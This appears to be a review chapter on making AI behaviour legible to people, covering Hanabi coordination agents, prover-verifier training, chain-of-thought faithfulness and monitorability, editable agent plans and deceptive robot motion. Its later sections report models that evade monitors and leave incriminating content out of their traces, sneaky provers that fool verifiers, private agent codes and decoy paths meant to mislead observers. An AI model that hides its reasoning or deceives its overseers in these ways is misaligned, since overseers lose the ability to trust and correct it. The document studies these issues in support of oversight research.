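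Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, analysed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Whether the system explained itself made no significant difference. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. If explanations make right and wrong advice equally persuasive, they would be expected to increase trust without improving decisions, but neither review tested this directly.

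### Making advice cheaper to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, reply that many of these explanations failed because they did not make the advice any easier to check. They argue that people who accept wrong advice may be making a reasonable choice about effort. If a check always finds the mistake, it is worth making when

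cost of checking < probability that the advice is wrong × cost of the mistake

Suppose the advice is wrong one time in five and a mistake wastes 10 minutes. Checking then saves 2 minutes on average, so a user who needs 5 minutes to work out the answer herself does better to accept the advice. Even a faithful explanation makes checking worthwhile only if it lets her verify the answer in less than 2 minutes.

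In five studies, 731 people solved mazes with the help of a simulated AI while the researchers varied the difficulty of the task, the difficulty of the explanation and the reward for a correct answer. All three affected how much people over-relied on the AI, and explanations reduced over-reliance in some conditions. Mazes suit this argument well, because checking whether a proposed route hits a wall is much easier than finding a route. A saliency map on a medical scan can show a doctor which parts of the image influenced the system, but she still has to make the diagnosis herself to know whether the system was right.

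The same reasoning may explain a result from Huang and colleagues' first experiment on critical states, in which 72 people judged agents that played Pong. When the summary showed the paddle moving the wrong way, people trusted the agent much less and were more willing to take control. When the summary instead omitted a situation that the agent had failed to recognise as critical, trust did not fall significantly, and people were only slightly more willing to take control. Someone who knows the game can easily see that a move is wrong, but will notice that a situation is missing only if they think of it themselves.

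## Teams of several agents, and people who join them

An explanation usually goes from one system to one user. In a team, each member may know something the others don't, so everyone is an observer as well as an agent. When a teammate acts, the others can use her choice to infer what she has seen.

### A hand of Hanabi

Researchers often study this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Each of the deck's five colours has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team builds a pile in each colour from 1 up to 5 and scores a point per card, so a perfect score is 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. A hint points out all the cards of one colour or one number in a teammate's hand. The team starts with eight hints, gets more by discarding, and loses the game after three wrong plays.

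Suppose Alice and Bob have played only the green 1. Alice sees that Bob holds a green 2, which he could play next. He has no other green cards and no other 2s, and neither does she. She points to the card and tells him it is green.

Taken literally, the hint leaves nine possible cards, two of which are 2s, so Bob has a 22 percent chance of playing the card successfully. If Alice had told him it was a 2, his chance would have been 20 percent. He needs both hints to be certain, which would use two of the team's eight.

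But Bob can also ask why Alice chose that hint. If he thinks she is four times as likely to give it when the card is playable as when it is not, the odds that it is playable become 8 to 7, or 53 percent. If they have agreed to point out a colour only when the card is playable, the hint makes him certain. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) uses this convention to show how "green" can come to mean "playable" as well. Bob is doing inverse planning, except that he infers hidden cards instead of a hidden goal.

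Players can also communicate without giving hints. If Bob doesn't play a card that Alice has marked as playable, she may infer that he is doing something more urgent.

### How agents trained together develop private conventions

*Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song and colleagues, 2018) turns this kind of reasoning into a calculation that every agent in the team can repeat. The method uses an imaginary coordinator who sees only what all the players can see, such as the hints and the cards already played. The coordinator keeps a "public belief", the probability of each hidden card.

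Before each turn, the coordinator chooses a complete rule for the next player, saying what she will do for every hand she might be looking at. She applies the rule to the hand she actually sees. The others know the rule, so they can eliminate every hand for which it would have produced a different action:

P(hidden cards | action) ∝ P(hidden cards) × (1 if the rule gives that action for those cards, otherwise 0)

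These agents know one another's rules exactly and share the random numbers used to select those rules, whereas an observer of a robot has to guess how rational it is. Hanabi has about 62 trillion possible pairs of opening hands, too many for the full calculation, so Foerster and colleagues approximate it by tracking each card separately and sampling possible hands.

Their agents averaged 24.17 points out of 25 in two-player games and got a perfect score in 59 percent of them. About 40 percent of the information the agents had about their cards came from conventions rather than literal hints and card counting.

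The researchers worked out some of these conventions by reading records of the games. A hint about red or yellow meant "play your newest card", and the partner did so more than 80 percent of the time. Players usually know least about their newest card, so the convention saves hints. The agents may have used two colours because the rules forbid hinting at a colour that the partner doesn't hold. A random hand of five contains a red card 69 percent of the time, but a red or yellow one 93 percent of the time.

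A person who joined this team would understand the word "red" but not the message it carried. Agents trained separately have the same problem with each other. In self-play, the usual training method, an agent practises with copies of itself, so any code that the copies share will work. To test whether the code works with other partners, researchers use cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. One self-play agent, SAD, averaged 23.97 points with itself but 2.52 in cross-play. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) had already found that pairs of separately trained agents scored only slightly above zero.

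### Training for an unfamiliar partner

The first remedy changes what the agents can use as a code. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one, and they score only if they choose the same lever. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained together settle on one of the nine, but a stranger can't know which, so two separately trained agents match about one time in nine and score 0.11 on average. They would do better to choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one they can both identify.

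Other-play finds that solution by shuffling the labels during training. It maximises

average score of agent 1 with a relabelled copy of agent 2, over all relabellings that leave the game unchanged

In Hanabi, each agent sees the colours in its own random order, so one agent's red may be the other's blue. A convention such as "red means play your newest card" then stops working, and the agents have to find strategies that don't depend on a particular colour.

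Hu and colleagues had 20 members of a board game club, none of them expert players, play one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, and they lost all three lives in 45 percent of games with the first and 85 percent with the second. Unlike the self-play agents that did very badly in cross-play, this one averaged 20.99 points with separately trained versions of itself, yet it still scored much lower with people.

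Relabelling also leaves some private codes intact. One other-play agent used a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are shuffled. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, proved a more general limit, that several strategies can tie for the best other-play score and still be incompatible with one another. Adding a tie-breaking rule solves the formal problem, but they point out that this kind of training is supposed to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking.

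Off-belief learning trains an agent to interpret its partner's earlier moves as if a random player had made them, while assuming that everyone will play well from now on. At each training step, the method draws a new set of hidden cards that fits the literal hints and scores the agent's next action as if those were the real cards. The agent therefore gains nothing from guessing why its partner gave a hint.

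In the hand above, Bob would put his chance at 22 percent after hearing "green", and would wait. Alice would learn to give the second hint because she expects him to use facts well. Training can then add a second level, in which the agent assumes that earlier moves came from a first-level player, who tends to share useful facts. Bob can now infer that the green card is probably worth playing, much as the listener reasons in the rational speech act model.

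The researchers show the difference in a small game where Alice sees a pet and Bob has to guess whether it is a cat or a dog. She can switch on a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove the barrier that hides the pet from him. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Self-play agents used the light, but "on" meant dog in some training runs and cat in others, so paired agents from different runs lost 10 points about half the time. Off-belief agents removed the barrier and earned a net 5 points with every partner.

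The table gives average scores in two-player Hanabi from *Off-Belief Learning*. The last column shows scores when paired with a bot trained to copy people's games on an online platform.

| Training | With itself | With a separately trained agent of the same kind | With the bot that copies people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play (SAD) | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
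| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

(The SAD agents used different network designs, so their row is not directly comparable with the others.)

Without conventions, the level 1 agent scores about 3 points lower when paired with itself, but it does much better than the other-play agent when paired with the bot that copies people. The higher levels recover the lost points without losing compatibility. It is hard to judge how close a score of 16.76 comes to human teamwork. Pairs of people on one Hanabi site average 17, according to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021), but *The Hanabi Challenge* warns that online players often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach, which distorts the records. The bot is also only a stand-in for a human partner, who would notice that her hints were not working and might try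 something else.

### Training with models of people

A third remedy is for the agent to practise with an imitation of the people it will meet. Carroll, Shah, Ho and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and aim to serve as many soups as possible. If both try to step onto the same square, neither moves, so each needs to anticipate the other.

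The researchers trained a model to mimic human players, then trained an agent to be a good partner for that model. Agents trained through self-play did very well when paired with themselves, but when paired with the human model they did much worse than the agent trained for it. The pattern was the same with real people, though weaker. The agent's advantage seemed to come from adapting to what its partner was doing. In a parallel test with a planning algorithm, a model of human play helped only when it was the exact model of the planner's partner.

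Other researchers replace the single human model with a varied pool of practice partners. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) shows how this can fail. A person who dislikes onions collects only tomatoes, and the agent adds onions to her soup, which makes it worthless. All the partners in the agent's pool tried to maximize the score, so it had never trained with one that had other preferences. The paper recommends including partners with such preferences, even when these lower the score.

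*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trains an agent on deliberately different conventions. In one Overcooked kitchen, people scored higher with this agent than the 3.25 they would average with an expert human partner, though the evidence was borderline (p = 0.045). The researchers examined 5,000 moments from these games and could match 47 percent to a particular convention with a probability above one half. This leaves unclear whether the people were following conventions the agent had practised or the agent had become more adaptable.

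A designer can also help the person without changing the agent's training. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) adds a separate program that predicts the agent's next few moves and draws them on the screen as arrows. The person might infer from two arrows to the right and one up that the agent is taking its ingredient to a particular pot. She can plan around the agent's next moves without learning its conventions, but she has to work out their purpose herself.

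### Paying an agent to reveal its goal

All these remedies try to prevent misunderstandings. An agent can also receive a reward for being informative. Strouse and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, consider agents that know a goal their partners or opponents don't. The total that the agent maximises takes this form:

ordinary reward + w × I(action; goal | state)

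Here I is mutual information, the average amount by which an action reduces an observer's uncertainty about the goal. A positive w encourages the agent to reveal its goal, and a negative w encourages it to hide the goal, for instance from a competitor.

Suppose an agent with two equally likely goals reaches a junction. Its turn carries 1 bit of information if it always turns left for one goal and right for the other, and none if it turns the same way for both. If it turns left 90 percent of the time for the first goal and 10 percent of the time for the second, the turn carries 0.53 bits. With w at 2, that would add 1.06 units of reward, so the agent would accept a detour that reduced its reward by 1 unit.

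This reward is attractive because it fits easily into standard methods for training large neural networks. Strouse and colleagues also hope that agents trained to share their intentions will be easier for people to understand. But an agent that consistently turns left for the right-hand goal and right for the left-hand one gets the same score as an agent that turns towards its goal. The formula measures what an observer who already knows the agent's habits could infer, whereas the legibility score for robot arms is based on what a newcomer would expect. If the natural direction also takes the least effort, the ordinary reward will usually favour it. Where two signals take equal effort, as with the light in the pet game, the agent could earn the full bonus with a code that nobody else understands.

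### When the team scores well but the person is unhappy

Most of these researchers judge a partner by the team's score. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, also asked people what they thought of their partner. They compared an other-play agent with SmartBot, a hand-written program that follows common human conventions. The researchers expected the other-play agent to score higher and be more popular, because its training had prepared it to play with strangers.

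Twenty-nine adults played a practice game, then three games with each agent. They didn't know which agent was which, and the order varied between participants. They rated the partnership after every game and compared the two agents at the end. Nineteen participants rated their experience of Hanabi above 5 on a scale of 1 to 7.

Scores with the two agents did not differ significantly (p = 0.709). They improved between the first three games and the last three, which suggests that people were still learning. But at the end, participants significantly favoured SmartBot on all seven questions about preference, trust, mutual understanding, reliability and skill, and considered it the better Hanabi player. Only their answers about mental workload were split, and comments suggest that some people found the other-play agent undemanding because they had given up on it. One participant complained of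 giving it information that "he just throws away".

Some of the people who did best with the other-play agent still disliked it. The table shows the three participants who reached 24 points in a game with it, followed by the participant with the highest total across all six games. Each total in the table covers three games, so the maximum is 75.

| Participant | Total with other-play | Total with SmartBot | Preference for SmartBot, out of 7 |
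|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 57 | 28 | 7 |
| 20 | 70 | 35 | 7 |
| 19 | 68 | 48 | 7 |
| 2 | 68 | 54 | 6 |

These four are not typical, and the person with the largest difference scored 57 points more with SmartBot. Because the differences were so large and only 29 people took part, the study could have missed a real difference in average score. Still, a designer who chose partners for these four by score alone would have given each of them the one they didn't want.

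Experienced players rated the other-play agent significantly lower than novices did on teamwork, comfort and how well they understood its intentions, but the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which is difficult with a partner whose moves don't fit any pattern they know. Other-play also keeps an agent from inventing private conventions without teaching it the ones people already use. It assumes a partner trained to play with strangers, whereas keen Hanabi players often agree on conventions before a game and review them afterwards.

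The study measured legibility by asking people whether they understood the agent, not by asking them to predict its next move. Someone annoyed by the agent's wasted turns might say she doesn't understand it even if she could predict those turns.

A larger study supports the main result. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, had 241 people play with a selection of eight agents, including three off-belief agents and one that moved at random. They had first measured how the agents behaved in games with other agents, and then looked for measurements that predicted people's preferences. The human-AI team's score was only a weak predictor. Better predictors included how varied an agent's actions were, how well it played with other kinds of agents, and how often it made obviously good or bad moves.

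An obviously bad move might be discarding a card that the player knows is playable. An agent may have a reason for such a move, perhaps to send a signal, but a partner who doesn't know the code sees only a blunder. Siu and colleagues conclude that training should reward points and also discourage actions that look irrational to people. Avoiding such actions is close to what task-planning researchers call explicability. The evidence is correlational and comes from only eight agents, so one unusual agent could strongly affect the result. It doesn't show that training an agent to avoid apparent blunders would make people like it more.

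Neither study included a human partner for comparison, but *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) does. It reports a set of studies for developing questionnaires about how cooperative a partner seems. In one, 94 people played two games of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based agent derived from human play, and two with an agent that had learned by playing with the rule-based one. This design can separate dislike of a particular agent from the ordinary frustration of playing Hanabi with a stranger.

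### Messages between language-model agents

Agents built on language models can send one another ordinary sentences, which seem much easier to follow than hints about coloured cards. In *LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination* (2023), a person and a language-model agent talk by text or speech while they play Overcooked together. The person can ask the agent what it meant, and if she misunderstands a message, the team is likely to suffer.

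When agents write only to one another, their messages can work without anyone outside the team understanding them, even if the words are readable. In Hanabi, an agent's hint "Your second card is red" can be clear and true, but an outsider would not guess that it means "play your newest card". Language-model agents that train together and earn rewards only for the team's results have the same incentive to give ordinary phrases private meanings. They also start with a strong advantage in staying understandable, because they learned language from people and the usual meanings already work. We can't tell from the card games which influence is stronger.

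Cross-play suggests a way to check whether outsiders can understand a team's messages. A researcher could show a person, or an agent from outside the team, a message that one agent sent to another and ask what the recipient should do next. If the recipient acts correctly but the outsider can't work out what the recipient should do, the outsider lacks information needed to interpret the message. That could be a private convention or just shared context from earlier in the task, so the outsider should see the earlier messages too. Asking only whether the message is clear would not reveal the problem, since the hint about the red card would pass that test.

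## Language-model agents whose plans and reasoning people read

People who ask a language-model agent to book a trip or repair a program seldom watch it work. Instead, they read text about the work. The agent may show them a plan before it starts and a summary when it finishes, and the software around it logs its actions, such as the pages it opened and the files it changed. They may also see a reasoning trace, the text the model writes while working towards an answer or action. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) point out in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* that the developers of the best-known closed models give outsiders only summaries of these traces.

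The log records what happened, but it can be very long and does not include reasons. The model itself writes the plan, the summary and the trace, and any of them can be wrong about what it did or why.

### Legible text that is not faithful

Legible text, which a reader can easily follow and check, may still not be faithful to what produced the behaviour. Suppose an agent is choosing a hotel near a conference, and the phrase "the obvious choice for conference guests" on one hotel's page sways the agent towards that hotel. In its trace, the agent compares prices and walking distances and concludes that this hotel is the best value. Every figure is correct and the argument is easy to follow, but without that phrase the agent would have chosen another hotel and argued for it just as clearly.

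To test whether a model's reasoning trace reflects how it reached its answer, researchers change the prompt or the trace and see whether the answer changes. *TRACE* (2026) summarises three results of this kind. Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that traces can misreport the factors behind an answer. Lanham and colleagues (2023) found that a model may give the same answer even when its trace is cut short or corrupted. Chen and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models that had used a hint to reach an answer mentioned the hint less than half the time.

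Whether this matters depends on what the reader needs to know. If a model gives her a solution to a maths problem, she can check each step, so it doesn't matter how the model found it. With the hotel, she can check the price and the distance, but she also needs to know whether the same kind of phrase will mislead the agent next time, and she could learn that only from a faithful account.

### Training a strong model to write for a weaker one

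Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied only legibility in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family to solve grade-school maths problems, with correct answers as the only goal. Its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging those from less heavily trained models, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

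The researchers then tried training with two models. A strong model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, estimates whether each solution is correct. In each round, the verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from provers from earlier rounds. The prover is then trained in two roles. It earns reward for solutions that convince the verifier, which must be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky role.

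Each solution's reward depends on how its verifier score compares with the average for solutions that the prover wrote for the same problem in the same role. If the score is above average, the size of the reward is the difference, and its sign depends on whether the solution suits the role. Solutions that score at or below average get −1. The table shows the rewards for four invented solutions.

| Solution | Verifier's score, relative to the average | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
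|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and convincing | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Wrong but convincing | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Correct but unconvincing | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | −2 | −1 | −1 |

A helpful prover therefore gets no reward for a correct solution that the verifier rates as unlikely to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but training went worse. They think the helpful and sneaky roles developed different styles, so the verifier could identify the sneaky prover's solutions without checking the maths.

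The verifier is an observer model. The sneaky prover looks for solutions that the verifier misjudges, and the verifier trains on these in the next round. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. An early sneaky solution gave 5 times 9 as 36. A later one multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, did the remaining arithmetic correctly, and arrived at 75.

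When the researchers dropped the roles and rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, the prover's accuracy eventually fell below 20 percent in each round. People did not get significantly better at judging its solutions from one round to the next, although that result comes from a flawed pilot study.

### What the human test showed

To test whether solutions written for a small model were also clear to people, the researchers gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. They collected 15,983 judgements and excluded four people who did no better than guessing. As training went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately.

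By the end, these solutions were about as legible as those the model had written before either kind of training. The method made the model more accurate without making its solutions harder to check, which is less than the paper's title suggests. Accuracy rose about half as much as it did with training for correct answers alone, and the researchers call this shortfall a "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the final accuracy at 60 percent with the method and 80 percent with training for correct answers alone.

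The researchers also report that people found the sneaky prover's solutions harder to judge in later rounds. This evidence is much weaker because it comes from the same pilot study, in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so they may simply have become tired or careless.

Training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power, but became unstable when the verifier was ten times smaller than that. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that better settings would have fixed both failures. The method also needs problems with known answers, and the researchers tried it only on school maths, where people can check a solution in under a minute.

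### Separating the solution from the explanation

In this experiment, people read the same text that the model used to solve the problem. Kirchner and colleagues suggested using one model to find the answer and a second to make its working readable. Kim and Lee built such a system, with a solver trained only for accuracy and a translator trained against a verifier.

The solver alone answered 57.0 percent of test problems correctly, and the translated solutions were correct for 56.9 percent. A single prover trained in roughly the original way scored 22.3 percent. The models were much smaller than those in the 2024 work, and the single prover could not reason before writing its proof, which Kim and Lee say may explain much of its poor result. They did not test the translations with people.

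They call the translator faithful when it gives the same final answer as the solver, which it did 99.8 percent of the time. This is a much weaker sense than the usual one, because the translator can write an entirely new argument for the answer and still count as faithful. In the hotel example, it could leave out the phrase on the web page, just as the original trace did.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes "self-proving models", which must convince a fixed, hand-written checker each time they answer. According to the paper, most work on verifying a model's output either uses the checker only for training or assumes that the checker is always right. The paper's own mathematical model allows the checker to make mistakes, which is closer to the situation of a person with 45 seconds to decide.

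### Do traces stay readable as models improve?

Roytburg and colleagues tested how much a reasoning trace helps a weaker model. They took 84,396 traces from 12 open models, gave two small models the first part of each trace, and recorded how often the small models could finish the problem. A trace that skips steps helps a small model little, even if a strong model could fill in the missing steps.

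They report that more accurate models tended to write less helpful traces, with a correlation of −0.39. Their overall rankings suggest a weaker pattern, with a correlation of only about −0.17 between accuracy and helpfulness ranks across all 12 models. The four most accurate models ranked 11th, 9th, 1st and 3rd for helpfulness. The results are clearer on length. Magistral Small, which had some of the shortest traces, ranked last for helpfulness, and Kimi K2 Thinking, whose traces were long and often repetitive, ranked first.

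The readers in this study were small language models. The study compared finished models, so it can't show how a model's traces change during training. It also doesn't show whether the traces are faithful, since a weak model can learn to solve a problem from a trace even if the strong model solved it another way.

The laboratories' own research focuses more on whether a trace reveals what a model is doing. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argued that traces in human language give developers a chance to spot a model's intention to misbehave. They warned that this chance may be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

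People can test how far to rely on a model's trace by asking the model to change how it writes the trace while it solves a problem. If it can't, the trace is more likely to be a by-product of solving the problem. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little control over how they wrote their traces.

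That result was soon out of date. According to the system card for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, the model followed instructions to modify its trace in 60.9 percent of cases, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking (reported in Financial Express, *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*). These figures are for traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

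OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra's monitorability, or how well its developers can tell what it is doing, is lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its trace and can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when told to. OpenAI found no sign that it hides messages inside ordinary-looking text.

According to the same overview, Astra is better aligned and received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 coding tasks. If those flags depended partly on reading traces, less informative traces could account for some of the drop. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should consider that absence alongside the limits of monitoring.

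### Why the traces are changing

Two months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looked for causes. The researchers measured how well models reason without writing a trace, and how well they control the traces they do write. Models that predicted text better after their initial training could reason better without a trace, as could models with certain architectural changes. Reinforcement learning, and training on text written by other models, could increase control. The researchers call both measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their traces.

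Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times before producing any text, so more of the work can happen without leaving a readable trace. Fortune (2026) reports that this alarmed several safety experts, mainly because other companies might copy the technique and take it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable traces.

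During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's work. If the grader can see the trace, the model may learn to write traces that earn good scores. Kirchner and colleagues warned that this kind of pressure could make a model less accurate and encourage it to hide its intentions. Developers can remove the direct pressure by showing the grader only the answers and actions, but this would not undo the effects of architecture or initial training.

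Developers could also make reasoning more readable and easier to monitor by using a smaller model with a longer trace. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI's earlier research found that such a model can sometimes match a larger model with a short trace. The extra computation it needs is another form of legibility tax.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes an extra stage of training that rewards a model's reasoning trace for carrying information about its output. This stage uses no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to produce traces that satisfy one. Monitoring improved in all three models tested whose traces had become less informative, each for a different reason. Unsafe responses also became easier to predict in models with undamaged traces.

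The reward is a form of mutual information, like the reward Strouse and colleagues used to make agents reveal their goals. In principle, it has the same weakness, because a trace in a private code could carry as much information as one in plain English. The better monitoring results suggest that no such code developed here, but the reward itself doesn't prevent it.

### Plans that people can edit

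An agent's text is mainly useful for correcting the agent before it makes a mistake. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested this in *Plan-Then-Execute* with 248 people and six simulated everyday tasks, such as making a payment or choosing an itinerary. A language-model agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out. Depending on their group, people could edit the plan, intervene as the agent carried it out, do both or do neither. Those who could intervene could comment on the agent's next action or replace it.

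The table shows how often the agent reached the right result in three of the tasks, and on average across all six.

| Task | Neither | Intervene only | Edit plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plan put two transactions in one step | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| The plan was sound | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| The plan was sound, but the agent tended to pick the wrong itinerary | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
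| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Editing helped significantly with the two transactions, because the agent missed one of them unless someone changed the plan. Yet nearly nine in ten people who could edit the plan still got the wrong result. Editing did significant harm on the second task. Every sound plan started with a quality score of 5 out of 5, and the average fell to between 4.3 and 4.8 in the groups that could edit. Splitting a step would have fixed the transactions, but across all the tasks people used the split button only 126 times, compared with 183 for the add button and 394 for the delete button.

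He and colleagues also measured whether people trusted good plans and distrusted bad ones. People's trust was appropriate 75 to 97 percent of the time for the three sound plans but only 3 to 27 percent of the time for the three flawed ones, depending on the task and group. Someone who trusted almost every plan would produce this pattern. Being able to edit the plans did not make people's trust more accurate, and it left them more frustrated and under more mental strain. The flawed plans were for the riskier tasks, so people were not more suspicious when a mistake would matter most.

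A plan may be easy to read but hard to check. "Pay both bills" looks like a reasonable step unless the reader knows that the agent can make only one payment per step. If the reader's model of the task lacks that fact, she can't learn it from the plan.

### Approval requests and summaries

Letting people intervene during execution is similar to having the agent ask for approval before it acts. On the itinerary task, the option to intervene raised the success rate from 6 to 23 percent. More than three quarters of people still ended up with the wrong itinerary, although they could have caught the mistake by comparing the agent's choice with the original instructions. As with explanations of predictions, people accept wrong advice more readily when checking it takes effort.

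Frequent requests may be less useful than rare ones, because the reader learns little from each one about whether the action is risky. Suppose 5 of an agent's 100 actions are risky and it asks about all 5. If it also asks about 84 percent of the safe actions, only 6 percent of its requests concern a risky action. If it asks about 10 percent of the safe actions, the share rises to 34 percent.

*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) tested two small models on short requests, some of them ambiguous. One model asked a clarifying question about 84 percent of the clear requests, and the other about 90 percent. These questions were about what the requests meant, and the models were far weaker than current agents, so the numbers may not apply to approval requests. There is little direct evidence on how often people catch an agent's errors through approval requests.

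The same is true of summaries of long runs. A summary saves the reader from going through hundreds of log entries, but an agent that didn't notice its mistake will probably leave it out. A designer can make checking easier by linking each claim in the summary to the log entry that supports it. This helps readers catch false claims more than omissions, because the summary has no link for an action it leaves out.

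Users can learn more from an agent's plan if they can experiment with it. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) describes a tool that lets people edit the messages of a team of agents and then see what the agents do next. In eight study sessions, people made 24 edits, which made instructions more specific, simplified the task or changed the plan's goal. Rewriting a plan is also a rough test of its faithfulness, because if the agents carry on as before, the plan was not controlling what they did.

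### How much of the reader these systems represent

The verifier in prover-verifier training models only whether a reader would accept a solution, not what she already knows or expected, so two people who needed different explanations would get the same solution. Training with the sneaky prover at least exposes the verifier to ways a reader might go wrong, whereas training a system only to win approval does not reward it for being correct as well as convincing.

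Neither Bakker and Anwar's reward nor the plan display that He and colleagues tested includes a model of the reader. The display showed every step to everyone in the same way. An agent with an observer model could point out the steps where its plan departs from what the user expects, as model reconciliation does for planners. For the itinerary, it might say, "This option doesn't match the dates you gave." But it could do this only if it had detected the mismatch, in which case it would probably have picked a different itinerary.

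Language models learn from text that people wrote for other people, so they may represent their readers to some extent without special training. Readable output is weak evidence of this, because a model could produce it by copying a style that readers usually like. A better test would give the same agent two users who know different things about a task and check whether it tells each one the facts they are missing. The test should also add irrelevant details, as Verma and colleagues did in their experiments with robot behaviour, to check that the agent still does well when they are present.

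## When the observer model is used to conceal or mislead

An agent that can predict what a person will conclude from its behaviour can also choose behaviour that misleads her. It can use the same observer model to do this. The planner calculates her beliefs as before and changes only which belief it tries to strengthen or weaken.

### Decoys and ambiguous paths

Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive robot motion*, use the same belief formula as for legible motion, but look for the path that minimises

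∫ P(true goal | path up to t) dt

With two goals, the probabilities add up to 1, so minimising the probability of the true goal is the same as maximising the probability of the wrong one, and the robot heads for a decoy. With more goals, the planner can choose which false one to suggest. The planner can instead keep the observer undecided by minimising the difference between the probabilities of the two most likely goals.

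In the earlier worked example, a hand at (0, 0) reaches for a cup at (1, 3) while another cup stands at (−1, 3). The same formula gives these results:

| Path | Probability of the true cup when the hand reaches height 1 | Extra length |
|---|---|---|
| Legible, through (1, 1) | 92% | 8% |
| Straight | 71% | none |
| Ambiguous, up the middle to (0, 2) | 50% | 8% |
| Decoy, through (−1, 1) | 8% | 34% |

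When six novices designed deceptive paths for a dot on a screen, 67 percent of their paths exaggerated the movement towards a wrong goal and about 5 percent were ambiguous. The researchers then showed 234 people part of a path and asked them to guess the goal. A novice's path, a professional animator's and the planner's all misled people more than the straight path did. The planner's path revealed the real goal sooner than the novice's, which stayed near the wrong goal before leaving it.

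In a comparison with 313 people, the decoy was more deceptive than the ambiguous path, as the model predicted. The ambiguous path was designed to convey nothing, and it left many people unsure. But a surprising number were very confident that the dot was "clearly" heading for one of the goals, and many of them were wrong.

The decoy also worked in a test with a robot arm and 120 people. When the arm finally swung towards its real target, some people explained the change away. One thought the arm was only getting a better angle on the decoy.

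To see how deception affects people's opinion of a robot, Dragan and colleagues had 12 people play a game in which they tried to grab a bottle before the robot did. The robot moved predictably in two practice rounds and deceptively in the third. Afterwards people rated it a better opponent but trusted it significantly less. Seven thought it had deceived them on purpose. Of the other five, three thought the arm had to move that way, and two thought a programmer had scripted the motion. One person trusted the robot no less than before because it had broken no rules, but others trusted it less even though they agreed it had played fair.

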